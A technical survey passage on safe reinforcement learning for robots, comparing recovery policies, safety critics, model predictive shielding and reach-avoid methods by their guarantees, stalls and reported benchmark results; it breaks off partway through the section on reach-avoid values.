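With a threshold of 0.4, the robot walks straight through the doorway. Whether that is better depends on how risky the doorway really is. The table shows the results of 100 trials, assuming the robot can be harmed only in the doorway.

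| Threshold | True doorway risk | Arrivals | Violations | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the logs are identical whether the true risk is 0.15 or 0.5, so the designer can't use them to decide whether to raise the threshold. If the true risk is 0.15, the robot has been turning back from a risk half as large as the designer was willing to accept. If it is 0.5, the stall prevented 50 violations that a higher threshold would allow, because the critic's estimate is too low. A higher threshold would also permit riskier actions everywhere else in the building.

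More training may not help, because the critic learns from what the robot does and the robot never goes through the doorway. As the robot walks back and forth unharmed, the critic's risk estimates for the first two cells may fall. The network may also lower its estimate for the doorway somewhat as a result, but no trial tests whether it should. The examples collected before the task could even have caused the overestimate, because if engineers steer a robot in a doorway at the nearest obstacle, they steer it into the frame.

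Relabelling helps if there is another way to reach the goal. The task policy learns that stepping forward from the second cell only leads back to the first, which encourages it to try other routes. It could also learn that a slower, better-centred step has a risk of 0.28 and passes the test. If every way through the doorway has a risk above 0.3, the task policy learns that it can't reach the goal.

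### When to hand control back

The corridor robot also keeps switching between policies, which can make learning harder. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* by using one rule for taking control and a stricter one for returning it.

The recovery policy takes over when the robot enters a *trigger set* of states close to a fall. For a simulated four-legged robot, these were states in which its body was below 0.4 metres or above 0.55 metres, was tilted by more than about 15 degrees, or was moving sideways or rolling too fast. The program uses a simplified model of the robot's physics to predict what would happen under the task policy, and returns control only if the robot would stay out of the trigger set for the next $w$ steps of 0.016 seconds each. The task policy loses one point of reward for every step on which the recovery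 policy acts, so it learns to rely on the recovery policy less.

The table shows results for learning a "catwalk", in which the robot places its left and right feet close together. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Method | Falls | Uses of recovery policy | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead ($w=0$) | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| $w=5$ | 548 | 104,532 | 1,677 |
| $w=10$ | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
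| $w=15$ | 299 | 157,285 | 1,506 |
| $w=20$ | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

With a lookahead of 20 steps, about a third of a second, the rule reduced falls by 63%. It was meant to reduce use of the recovery policy, but at this setting it increased that use by 83%. Reward fell slightly, by less than the variation between runs.

Ending recovery late worked better in this task than starting it early, which lowered reward much more. When Yang and colleagues halved the sideways and rolling speeds that count as dangerous, with $w$ at 10, falls decreased from 335 to 275 but reward dropped from 1,575 to 677.

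Recovery RL had more falls than any other version and much less reward. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its safety critic, which they had pretrained on a policy that sought out violations. Like worst-case planning, the critic overestimated the danger from an ordinary task policy.

The difference was larger on a real robot. In the first batch of catwalk training, about ten trials, the recovery policy acted on 6.8% of steps under the new method and 75.6% under Recovery RL. The robot didn't fall with either method, so most of Recovery RL's interventions look like excess caution, although ten trials can't rule out a difference in rare falls. This result doesn't support the look-ahead rule, because planning took too much computing power for the real robot and each recovery lasted one second instead.

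A stricter hand-back rule would stop the switching, but it would not get the corridor robot through its doorway. If the rule checked two steps ahead from the first cell, it would predict that the task policy was about to enter the doorway, so the recovery policy would keep control indefinitely. The rule works better for walking because the trigger set is defined by the robot's posture, and the task policy can learn a gait that avoids the set and still moves forward.

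### Learning from shared control

Yang and colleagues also used relabelling. This is sound for the learning algorithm in the original Recovery RL, which can learn from actions that another policy chose, but it causes errors in PPO and similar algorithms, which assume that the current policy produced all the data. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) derived a correction in *SafeExplorer*.

In their design, the task policy $\pi_\theta$ acts inside a safe region and a fixed recovery policy acts outside it. The probability of a whole trial is a product with one factor for each action and one for each change of state. Only the factors for the task policy's own actions depend on its parameters $\theta$, so the others drop out of the gradient:

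$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb E\Bigl[\,G \sum_{t} m_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Bigr].$$

Here $J$ is the expected return when the two policies share control, $G$ is the return of a single trial, and $m_t$ is 1 if the task policy chose the action at step $t$ and 0 if the recovery policy did. Suppose the recovery policy chose the third and fourth actions of a five-step trial with an above-average return. The update makes the first, second and fifth actions more likely and leaves out the other two, although those two still affect the update through the return.

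The usual alternative, *importance sampling*, keeps every action and weights it by how likely the task policy was to choose it compared with the recovery policy. That ratio is undefined if the recovery policy always gives the same action in the same state, as many recovery policies do. The new formula doesn't use the recovery policy's probabilities, but it holds only if the state alone determines which policy acts. In the original Recovery RL, the switch also depends on the action that the task policy proposes, so the formula doesn't apply.

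SafeExplorer adds two more changes to PPO. The first is to how it values a state where recovery begins. Recovery steps earn no reward in training, so if the robot returns to the safe region after $k$ steps, the starting state is worth $\gamma^k$ times the value of the state where recovery ended. On the simulated four-legged robot Ant, recovery takes 159 steps on average. With a discount of 0.99, a recovery of that length leaves the starting state with only 20% of the later state's value, which gives the task policy a strong incentive to avoid recovery. On HalfCheetah, recovery takes about five steps on average, which leaves 95%.

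The second change is selective imitation. The task policy learns to copy the recovery policy's actions, but only from recoveries that succeeded.

### When recovery is unreliable

Daneshmand and colleagues tested SafeExplorer on Ant, HalfCheetah and a simulated Go1, a four-legged robot. The safe region consists of states close to an upright pose and grows during training. For each robot, they trained a recovery policy in advance to stand up and stay steady.

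The recovery policies for HalfCheetah and Go1 completed 97 to 100% of their recoveries without a fall. Ant's was weaker because its training had penalised strong motor commands. The same Ant recovery policy completed 91.3% of recoveries with SafeExplorer's task policy but only 70.4% with a version that lacked imitation, so its reliability depended on the states in which the task policy left the robot. Each figure comes from a single training run.

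These are the results for Ant, averaged over ten training runs. CPO is another method that trains a single policy under a cost limit.

| Method | Final reward | Falls in training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no recovery | 259 | 37,600 |
| Recovery RL, adapted | 76 | 51,987 |
| Yang and colleagues' method, adapted | 70 | 55,202 |
| CPO | 1,153 | 838 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,530 | 3,586 |
| SafeExplorer | 2,698 | 866 |

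The two earlier switching methods did worse than using no recovery policy. Daneshmand and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which the task policy keeps returning to dangerous states, recovery keeps failing, and the task policy never learns to avoid those states. But the test covered how the methods learn from recovery steps and left out other important parts of them. The adapted Recovery RL had no safety critic, and the adapted version of Yang and colleagues' method had no look-ahead rule. Both used SafeExplorer's safe region and recovery policy.

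The new gradient was not enough on its own. Ant earned a reward of 222 and fell about 50,000 times. With the calculated recovery values added, the reward was 174. The task policy learned to walk well only when it also imitated successful recoveries. Imitation didn't work without the new gradient either. When Daneshmand and colleagues kept imitation but put the recovery steps back into the gradient, training collapsed and the reward was 395.

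A policy that does well with recovery might fall over without it, so the researchers also switched recovery off after training. In a separate set of runs with a somewhat larger safe region, SafeExplorer's policy for Ant achieved a return of 3,124 without recovery, compared with 299 for PPO and 83 and 70 for the two adapted methods. On Go1, the policy still depended on recovery, which acted on about 5% of steps at the end of training. Switching it off reduced the average return from 5,384 to 4,800.

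SafeExplorer's fall counts leave out the training of the recovery policy, during which Ant fell 17,723 times. If those falls are included, PPO had about twice as many falls as SafeExplorer, rather than 43 times as many. CPO needed no such training, so it had far fewer total falls than SafeExplorer, but it earned less than half the reward. Several training runs can share one recovery policy, so these falls don't have to be repeated for each run. A poor recovery policy can also increase falls. On a fourth simulated robot, Walker2D, the worst policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO without recovery.

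The clearest stall came from a safe region that was too small. When Daneshmand and colleagues fixed its size at a quarter of the usual maximum, Ant fell only four times during training but earned a reward of 990. Ant gets one point for every step it stays healthy, and a trial lasts 1,000 steps, so it would earn about as much by standing still. Fixing the region at half the maximum raised the reward to 1,322 and the falls to 8,233. Letting the region grow during training worked much better than either fixed size, provided some falls are acceptable. If the robot can survive only a handful of falls, only the quarter-size region of the three would keep it intact, although the robot would not learn to walk.

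### Intervening for lack of evidence

A critic's risk estimate of 0.35 might come from thousands of similar examples or from almost none. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trains a critic that also estimates how uncertain it is, and the recovery policy takes over if either the estimated risk or the uncertainty is too high.

The critic outputs a risk estimate and three numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which determine the uncertainty

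$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}.$$

The value of $\nu$ grows with the amount of evidence for the estimate. With $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, the uncertainty is 0.5 when $\nu = 1$ and 0.05 when $\nu = 10$. The test on a real robot arm used limits of 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. A doorway with an estimated risk of 0.35 would be within the risk limit, but with $\nu = 1$ the robot would still turn back because the uncertainty is above its limit.

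This rule would prevent violations if the true risk were 0.5 but would stall the robot unnecessarily if it were 0.15. The critic learns from demonstrations of failures and recoveries, so a safe route that nobody demonstrated could look as unfamiliar as a dangerous one.

In the experiments, however, adding the uncertainty test improved both safety and task performance. The arm had to pick up a USB connector and plug it into a motherboard without pressing too hard or touching protected areas. Each method trained on the robot in three separate three-hour sessions. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per session and the success rate of the finished policy over 50 trials.

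| Method | Success | Unsafe events |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery (SERL) | 71% | 56 |
| Recovery, ordinary critic | 68% | 35 |
| SEVI, risk test only | 66% | 32 |
| SEVI, risk and uncertainty tests | 83% | 15 |

With only a risk test, recovery reduced unsafe events but slightly lowered the success rate. With both tests, unsafe events fell further, by more than half, and success rose by 17 percentage points. The robot also worked faster. After 175 minutes of training in one representative session, it took 7.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 11.4 seconds for the version with an ordinary critic.

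In separate tests of the critics on recorded trials, the full version of SEVI raised fewer false alarms than the version without uncertainty in all six settings. For the USB task with unfamiliar objects or cable layouts, it wrongly flagged 9% of safe trials, compared with 36% without uncertainty. Adding a second reason to intervene can't reduce false alarms if everything else stays the same, so the two versions must also have differed in some other way, perhaps in their risk limits.

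These results make it unlikely that the uncertainty test caused many additional stalls on this task, but they don't rule it out. Shithil and Liu don't count timeouts separately, so some of the 17% of trials that failed may have been stalls. A USB socket in a fixed place is also a favourable case, because the task policy had already trained on 50 successful demonstrations of reaching it.

Shithil and Liu acknowledge that the robot can switch repeatedly between the two policies early in training, when the task policy keeps proposing actions that fail the tests. In the representative session, interventions became less frequent as the task policy improved. But SEVI returns control as soon as the next proposed action passes both tests, and its recovery policy is rewarded only for lowering the estimated risk. If the only route to the goal fails either test, the robot can still go back and forth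 as it did in the corridor.

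## Can recovery itself make progress towards the goal?

The recovery policies in Recovery RL and SEVI choose actions only to reduce risk, so they can undo the task policy's progress. A recovery policy could instead choose actions that are safe and also bring the robot closer to its goal. This requires a way to tell which actions are safe, which *model predictive shielding* (MPS) does by simulating each action instead of relying on a learned safety critic.

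### Checking for a way back

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, designed MPS for robots whose physics the engineers know exactly. Its backup policy has two parts. One brings the robot towards a safe state of rest, such as standing upright or hovering. The other holds it there, inside a resting region that the engineers have verified in advance. At every control step, the program does the following:

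1. It simulates the state that the task policy's proposed action would lead to.
2. From that state, it simulates the backup policy for up to $N$ steps.
3. If the backup reaches the resting region without a violation, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

The safety proof works by induction. The robot starts in the resting region, so its first state is recoverable. From any recoverable state, either the task policy's action leads to another recoverable state, or the backup takes one more step along a path to rest already shown to be safe in simulation. Either way, the next state is recoverable.

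The first part of the backup policy determines how far the robot can go. Without it, only states in the resting region are recoverable, so the robot can't leave that region. Bastani tested this on a simulated cart that had to move to the right while balancing a pole. With only the second part of the backup, the cart was always safe but hardly moved. With both parts it travelled further, though not as far as with the task policy alone. In a test of 1,000 steps, compared with 200 in training, the cart was almost never in a safe state under the task policy alone, but it stayed completely safe under MPS.

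### The cost of braking

Suppose a robot's task policy drives it at 2 metres per second straight towards a goal behind a crate. Its backup policy brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so the robot needs 1 metre to stop. MPS lets the robot continue until its next action would leave less than 1 metre to the crate. The backup then brakes, and the robot stops just short of the crate. The task policy's next action is to drive forward again, the check fails, and the backup keeps the brakes on until time runs out. Neither policy steers round the crate, even if there is plenty of room.

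Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure this loss as *recovery regret*:

$$RR = \mathbb E_{s\sim\rho}\Bigl[\mathbb I(s)\,\bigl(V^*(s) - Q^*(s,\pi_{\text{backup}}(s))\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\mathbb I(s)$ is 1 if the backup takes over in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. $V^*(s)$ is the best return available from $s$, and $Q^*(s,\pi_{\text{backup}}(s))$ is the return if the backup chooses one action and the robot then behaves optimally. The average is over the states the robot visits, with less weight on later ones.

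The regret can look small even when the robot is stuck, because the formula assumes optimal behaviour after a single backup action. Suppose the goal is worth 10 and the stopped robot could reach it in 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, $V^*$ is 8.18. Braking for one more step delays arrival by one step and lowers the value to 8.10, so the regret is only 0.08. But if the robot brakes forever, it loses this much at every step. The total loss is the regret divided by $1-\gamma$, which is 8.18, the entire value of the task.

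Training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In many of Banerjee and colleagues' tests, MPS intervened more often as training went on. The task policy explored less and drove more directly at the goal, so obstacles blocked it more often.

### Planning a better recovery

Dynamic MPS (DMPS), which Banerjee and colleagues propose, uses the same check as MPS to decide when to intervene. When the check fails, a planner searches for the sequence of $n+1$ actions that maximises

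$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i R(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n),$$

subject to the condition that every state the plan leads to within its horizon is recoverable under the ordinary backup policy. $R$ is the task reward, and $Q$ is the task policy's learned estimate of the return that follows an action. The sum covers progress during the next few steps, while $Q$ estimates what happens afterwards. In front of the crate, the planner can compare passing on the left with passing on the right, and can prefer the left if $Q$ has learned that there is a puddle further along on the right.

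The robot carries out only the first action of the plan and then repeats the process. If the planner finds no valid plan, the ordinary backup takes over, so the safety proof still holds.

The task policy also learns from the planner. When the check rejects a proposed action, the program stores that action with a large penalty, then stores the planner's action with the reward it earned. The policy learns what to avoid and what to do instead. Under MPS, the only alternative it could learn from would be the backup's braking.

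Banerjee and colleagues prove that the recovery regret of DMPS is at most

$$2B\gamma^n + \epsilon_m,$$

where $B$ is the largest error in $Q$ over the states and actions it may have to evaluate, and $\epsilon_m$ is the planner's shortfall from the best plan after $m$ samples. The planner must be of a type that finds a plan if one exists and approaches the best plan as $m$ grows, so that $\epsilon_m$ goes to zero. If rewards are bounded, $Q$ is continuous, and the set of states and actions is closed and bounded, then $B$ is finite and the regret is of order $\gamma^n$. Under a different set of assumptions, which lets the robot's state range without limit, the bound is of order $n\gamma^n$.

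The bound is weak at the planning depths used in practice. With a discount of 0.99 and the experiments' five-step horizon, $\gamma^n$ is 0.95, so planning ahead reduces the bound by only 5%, and the accuracy of $Q$ matters far more than the horizon. Halving the bound would take 69 steps, and the computation needed for a thorough search grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The proof also compares the planner's choice with the best possible sequence of actions, a comparison that holds only if the best sequence passes through recoverable states. DMPS chooses better actions inside the recoverable region but does not enlarge it. If the only route to the goal goes through a doorway where the ordinary backup could not save the robot, DMPS stays outside, just as MPS does.

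### What planning achieved

Banerjee and colleagues tested DMPS on five simulated tasks with fixed surroundings and eight with moving obstacles. In the gate tasks, one or two circular walls rotate around the goal, and the robot must pass through a small opening in each. The hardest version, double-gates+, has thicker walls, so the robot has less time to get through. Each moving-obstacle task has a double-integrator form, in which the policy can set the robot's acceleration in any direction, and a differential-drive form, in which it controls two wheels. The table shows averages over five training runs, with at most 500 steps per trial.

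| Task | Interventions, MPS | Interventions, DMPS | Return, MPS | Return, DMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles, double integrator | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Single gate, double integrator | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Double-gates+, double integrator | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Moving obstacles, differential drive | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Double-gates+, differential drive | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

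The paper's text says the shield intervened an average of 24.7 times per trial with DMPS and 124.1 times with MPS over the eight tasks. Its table gives averages of 21.3 and 90.4, which fit the 76% reduction stated in the introduction. The reduction is large either way, although it is only 27% for the two-wheeled robot among moving obstacles.

On double-gates+ with a double integrator, the MPS backup kept pushing the robot back out of the first gate. By the end of training, most MPS runs could not get past that gate. DMPS got through the gates early in training, though it sometimes wandered at that stage because $Q$ was still inaccurate. In one early trial, the robot spent a long time trying to cross the second gate, retreated, and got stuck for a while before it succeeded. As training improved $Q$, these detours disappeared.

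Three methods without a shield (CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, and TD3 with a fixed penalty) had negative returns on all eight moving-obstacle tasks. Banerjee and colleagues explain that these policies learned from the penalties to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles. For example, TD3 had no violations on double-gates+ with a double integrator, but its return was −4.1. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian were unsafe as well, with between 1.7 and 12.1 violations per trial across the eight tasks. But the comparison favours DMPS because it can test actions in an exact simulation and the other three can't. With a single fixed obstacle in the way, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had returns of about 33 and 34, compared with 20.2 for DMPS, though they had 0.9 and 6.4 violations per trial.

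A longer planning horizon made less difference than one might expect from the theorem. On double-gates+, a one-step horizon did much worse than a five-step one. A nine-step horizon led to faster learning than a five-step one, but both reached the same final performance.

DMPS needs a perfect deterministic model, including the future movement of every obstacle. Planning also took 0.4 seconds per step whenever the shield intervened. A robot that chooses an action ten times a second would miss three decisions while waiting for a plan. The code was unoptimised Python running on a single processor core, so a faster version is plausible.

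### When the recoverable region is too small

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, replaced the exact model of the robot's dynamics with one learned from experience. The learned model uses Gaussian processes, which predict a range of likely next states instead of a single one. The program simulates one action of the task policy followed by the backup policy, and draws an ellipsoid around the likely states at each step. The task policy keeps control only if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe set and the last one lies inside a region where the backup policy can provably keep the robot.

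The designer sets the permitted probability of a violation at each step, and these probabilities add up over a trial. A limit of 0.0001 per step gives at most a 10% chance of a violation in 1,000 steps. This guarantee requires a well-calibrated model. Some violations occurred early in training, before the model had enough data.

Goodall and Belardinelli's results for a cart that earns reward only by moving at a target speed with its pole upright (*cartpole2*) show how much return the shielded methods can give up:

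| Method | Model of the dynamics | Return | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process shielding | learned | 30.7 | 1.000 |
| MPS | exact | 43.2 | 1.000 |
| DMPS | exact | 65.1 | 1.000 |
| CPO | none | 152.0 | 0.980 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | none | 171.0 | 0.811 |

The results for the three shielded methods vary too much between training runs to rank them reliably, but all three are far below CPO. MPS and DMPS also had an easier version of the task, without noise or disturbances.

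The most extreme case was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns one point for every step it stays healthy, plus a reward for moving forward. The Gaussian-process shield overrode the task policy at all 1,000 steps, and the robot stayed perfectly safe and earned exactly 1,000 points. MPS and DMPS earned the same score, and CPO earned only 1,005, so the benchmark's reward hardly distinguishes a robot that hops from one that stays put.

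Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the Hopper result to the quality of the backup controller and the size of the region that engineers could verify for it. They describe the cartpole2 result only as a trade-off between safety and reward, but a small verified region may be the cause there too. Another possible cause is that the task policy trains inside the learned model with the shield off, so it doesn't learn to avoid interventions. That can't explain the low return of DMPS, which trains with its shield on.

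The small region did not hurt performance on every task. On a course with an obstacle between the start and the goal, Gaussian-process shielding scored 22.9, compared with 20.2 for DMPS and −1.8 for MPS.

### Learning a better backup

If the recoverable region is too small, a better backup policy can enlarge it. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train one with reinforcement learning in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, PS2-RL, starts from a small *base set* around a state of rest, where a simple controller provably keeps the robot safe. The learned backup only has to reach this set. It scores $\beta^k$ for getting there safely in $k$ steps, where $\beta$ is slightly below 1, and zero if it violates safety or never arrives. Training therefore favours fast recoveries, and a faster backup can save the robot from more states within a fixed time limit.

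While the robot is running, the program simulates the learned backup from the current state. It counts the state as recoverable only if the simulation reaches the base set in time without a violation, so nobody has to prove that the backup works everywhere. A badly trained backup makes the set of recoverable states smaller but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

In a second stage, the task policy trains with a filter attached to its output. Like the filters based on barrier functions, this one picks the allowed action nearest to the proposed one. An action is allowed if it keeps enough safety margin along the whole simulated recovery. The training program can calculate how changing the proposed action would change the filtered one, so the policy learns to perform the task within the filter's limits.

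Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on a simulated drone flying a vertical loop. The top of the loop was half a metre above a ceiling that the drone was not allowed to cross, so some tracking error was unavoidable. With the learned backup, the drone could recover from 84% of task-relevant states, up from 60%, and from 69.3% of those near the ceiling, up from 35.5%. The table shows how closely the drone followed the loop, over ten training runs with 1,000 trials each. All four methods were safe in every trial.

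| Method | Position error |
|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 1.34 m |
| MPS | 1.99 m |
| Conventional barrier function | 3.71 m |

The first two rows differ only in the backup policy, so the comparison is good evidence that a larger recoverable region improves task performance. The fourth method's filter could correct the drone's thrust but not its rotation, which probably contributed to its large error.

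When Yun and colleagues added the filter only after training, the drone was still completely safe, but its tracking was 41 to 45% worse than when it trained with the filter. When they removed the filter from a finished policy, no trial was safe.

PS2-RL takes 0.62 milliseconds per decision for the drone on a graphics processor, far less than DMPS takes to plan, partly because PS2-RL doesn't search for a recovery plan. But its filter may still trap the robot at a wall, as other filters do. Training with the filter encourages the policy to avoid such traps, but the paper doesn't prove that it will.

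### Letting the task give way

A filter can also act too late, after the task policy has put the robot in a state where the motors aren't strong enough to carry out the correction. *RAYA* (Mahajan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts recovery inside the controller that chooses the action.

RAYA is built on *model predictive control*, which plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first, and plans again. The ordinary version minimises a weighted sum of tracking errors and control effort. RAYA adds two learned parts:

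- A network predicts the robot's smallest safety margin over the next stretch of time. The controller then penalises a plan if the predicted margin is below a threshold.
- A scheduler outputs a number $w$ between 0 and 1, which rises as the margin shrinks and changes the weights in the sum.

The weights on errors that can wait ($q_{\text{task}}$) and errors that matter for recovery ($q_{\text{rec}}$) become

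$$q_{\text{task}} = \max(\eta,\,1-\beta_T w)\,q^0_{\text{task}}, \qquad q_{\text{rec}} = (1+\beta_A w)\,q^0_{\text{rec}},$$

where $q^0$ are the normal weights and $\eta$ is the smallest share of the task weight that the designer allows. With invented settings of $\eta=0.2$, $\beta_T=0.9$ and $\beta_A=1$, a $w$ of 0.5 reduces the task weights to 55% and raises the recovery weights to 150%. For a drone, errors in sideways position can wait, while errors in tilt and rotation can't. The drone drifts off its path for a moment to stay upright, but the goal never disappears from the calculation.

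Mahajan and colleagues tested each controller in 4,200 simulated trials with a drone in strong wind and 3,000 with a small car on slippery patches. The table shows the percentage of trials the robot survived with RAYA and with three of the controllers they compared it with.

| Controller | Drone | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictive control | 34.2 | 35.9 |
| Learned margin, corrects the action afterwards | 34.5 | 39.4 |
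| Learned margin inside the controller | 37.5 | 40.6 |
| RAYA (margin inside, weights shift) | 40.8 | 48.7 |

Placing the margin inside the controller helped the drone more than the car, and shifting the weights helped the car more. Survival was low overall because the tests included conditions where no controller did well.

The drone's survival figures don't measure task completion. A trial counts as a success if the drone stays within its limits on height, tilt and rotation for 281 steps, however far it strays from the path. With shifting weights, its average sideways error rose from 0.295 to 0.390 metres, so the drone survived more often partly by following the path less accurately. When the researchers kept the weights fully shifted throughout, survival was about the same (40.9%) but the error was 0.537 metres. This suggests that most of the extra error with fully shifted weights comes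 from giving up accuracy when there is no need to.

The strongest results came from a real 35-gram drone, which had to fly six figure-eights in the wind from two fans. In half the flights it carried an unexpected 3-gram attachment, and in the other half one motor received only 60% of its commanded power. RAYA completed all ten missions, although the drone touched the floor once before flying on. Three other controllers, including one that used the learned margin to correct actions afterwards, completed none of their ten. More than 90% of the corrections that controller attempted were beyond the motors' limits.

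Ten flights per controller is a small sample, but a difference of ten to zero is unlikely to be luck. But RAYA has no safety proof. The learned margin is an estimate, and the controller can accept a plan that violates the threshold, although the plan then incurs a penalty. Mahajan and colleagues prove only that the learned parts cannot loosen the controller's existing hard limits, and that the penalised form of the margin cannot make a solvable planning problem unsolvable.

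### Leaving the task policy alone

Berrueta and colleagues object to filters for another reason. A racing car is fastest near the limit of its tyres' grip, where models are least reliable and filters interfere most. Their design leaves the task policy's actions unchanged until it switches once to the recovery policy.

The recovery policy follows a reference motion, and the engineers certify a *tube* around it. They measure the distance $L$ from the reference in a way that takes the car's dynamics into account, and prove that under the recovery policy

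$$L(t) \le e^{-c(t-\tau)}\,L(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the time of the switch and $c$ is the rate of recovery. If $c$ is 2 per second, the distance falls to 14% of its starting value within a second. The proof also allows for disturbances and model errors. If they push the car away from the reference at a speed of at most $\bar d$, the car stays inside a tube of radius $r$ as long as $\bar d \le cr$, and its distance eventually settles at $\bar d/c$ or less. With $c=2$, $r=1$ and $\bar d=0.5$, the car ends up within 0.25 of the reference.

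To decide how long the task policy may continue, the program tracks $V = L^2/2$, which must not exceed $E = r^2/2$. If $\dot V$ is the current rate of change of $V$ under the task policy and $K$ is a limit on how fast that rate can change, the task policy can safely continue for

$$h = \frac{-\dot V + \sqrt{\dot V^2 + 2K(E-V)}}{K}$$

seconds. For example, with $E=0.5$, $V=0.3$, $\dot V=0.4$ and $K=2$, it has 0.29 seconds. The program can repeat the calculation before that time is up, and the task policy keeps control as long as there is time left. Calculating $\dot V$ and $K$ does require some knowledge of how the car moves under the task policy, even though that policy needs no safety certificate of its own.

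The equation that defines the controller allows only one switch, to the recovery policy, which then stays in control. Whether the robot still makes progress depends on the reference motion. For example, a car keeps lapping if the reference is a slower lap of the same track, but stalls if the reference is a stop at the side of the track.

Berrueta and colleagues report that their system repeatedly recovered a full-size racing car from an aggressive racing line in the rain, so something must have returned control to the task policy between recoveries. An engineer could add a rule that does this without losing the guarantee, because the proof applies to a switch from any point inside the tube. But if the task policy then left the tube in the same place every time, the robot would go back and forth like the one in the corridor.

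### Models, and what happens after recovery

The table compares what the designs require and how they return to the task.

| Design | Model | Response to danger | After the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | exact, deterministic | backup heads for a state of rest | task policy resumes when its next action passes the check |
| DMPS | exact, deterministic | planner seeks safe progress | as in MPS |
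| Gaussian-process shielding | learned, with uncertainty | backup heads for a verified region | as in MPS |
| PS2-RL | known, deterministic | filter adjusts the task policy's action | filter stops adjusting |
| RAYA | approximate | controller shifts its priorities | weights return to normal |
| Contraction-based recovery | recovery dynamics, with a bound on errors | recovery policy follows a reference | recovery policy keeps control |

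The differences between the models matter when the floor is wet. Suppose the robot from the crate example can brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared instead of 2. It now needs 1.33 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, but MPS and DMPS still assume 1 metre, so they start braking too late and the robot hits the crate. PS2-RL relies on the same kind of model and could make the same mistake.

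A Gaussian-process model would predict the longer stopping distance only after it had enough data from wet floors. The contraction-based proof would still hold if the engineers had allowed for a large enough error in advance, but a larger allowance can leave less of the track inside the certified tube. RAYA's drone coped with a weakened motor that was not in its model, which is encouraging for wet floors, but no theorem bounds how much weakening it could tolerate.

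## Can reaching the goal be made part of the guarantee?

The safety proofs for MPS, PS2-RL and Gaussian-process shielding still hold if a robot stops in front of a crate and never moves again. To rule this out, control engineers define a single number that is positive only if the robot reaches its goal and stays safe on the way. They then calculate or learn this number for every state.

### One number for safety and arrival

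Let $g(s)$ be the safety margin in state $s$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and let $l(s)$ be the target margin, which is the robot's depth inside the goal region. Both are positive when the robot meets the requirement, so $l$ is negative outside the goal. The score of a run $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ is

$$\max_{\tau\ge 0}\ \min\Bigl\{\,l(s_\tau),\ \min_{0\le\kappa\le\tau} g(s_\kappa)\Bigr\}.$$

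For each time $\tau$, the formula takes the lower of the target margin at that moment and the smallest safety margin up to then. The score is the highest of these values over all times. A robot that passes a wall with 0.2 metres to spare and then gets 0.5 metres inside the goal scores 0.2. If it cuts 0.1 metres into the wall on the way, it scores −0.1. If it stops for good 2 metres short of the goal and 1 metre from the nearest wall, it scores −2. Unlike in a weighted sum, extra clearance can't make up for failing to arrive, nor can arriving make up for a collision.

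The *reach-avoid value* $V(s)$ is the best score the robot can secure from $s$. If there are disturbances, the value comes from a game in which the controller maximizes the score and the disturbance minimizes it. The disturbance must stay within a fixed bound, which corresponds to the uncertainty set in robust planning. If $V(s)$ is positive, some controller brings the robot safely to its goal under any disturbance within that bound.

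*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is the standard way to calculate this value for a machine whose state $x$ changes at the rate $f(x,u,d)$ under action $u$ and disturbance $d$. The calculation starts at a deadline $T$, where $V(x,T)=\min\{g(x),l(x)\}$ because there is no time left to move. It then works backwards in small steps of length $\delta$:

$$V(x,t)=\min\Bigl\{g(x),\ \max\bigl\{l(x),\ V(x,t+\delta)+\delta\,\max_u\min_d \nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d)\bigr\}\Bigr\}.$$

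The last term is the value a moment later, after the best action and the worst disturbance. The outer minimum caps the value at the current safety margin, and the inner maximum means that being at the goal now counts as reaching it.

Traditional programs store $V$ on a grid of states, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at about six variables. A walking robot has dozens, so researchers either simplify the model or train a neural network to approximate $V$.

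### The value of standing still

A network trained by reinforcement learning usually has no deadline. It learns from an equation that links the value of each state to the value of the next state $s'$:

$$V(s)=\min\Bigl\{g(s),\ \max\bigl\{l(s),\ \max_u V(s')\bigr\}\Bigr\}.$$

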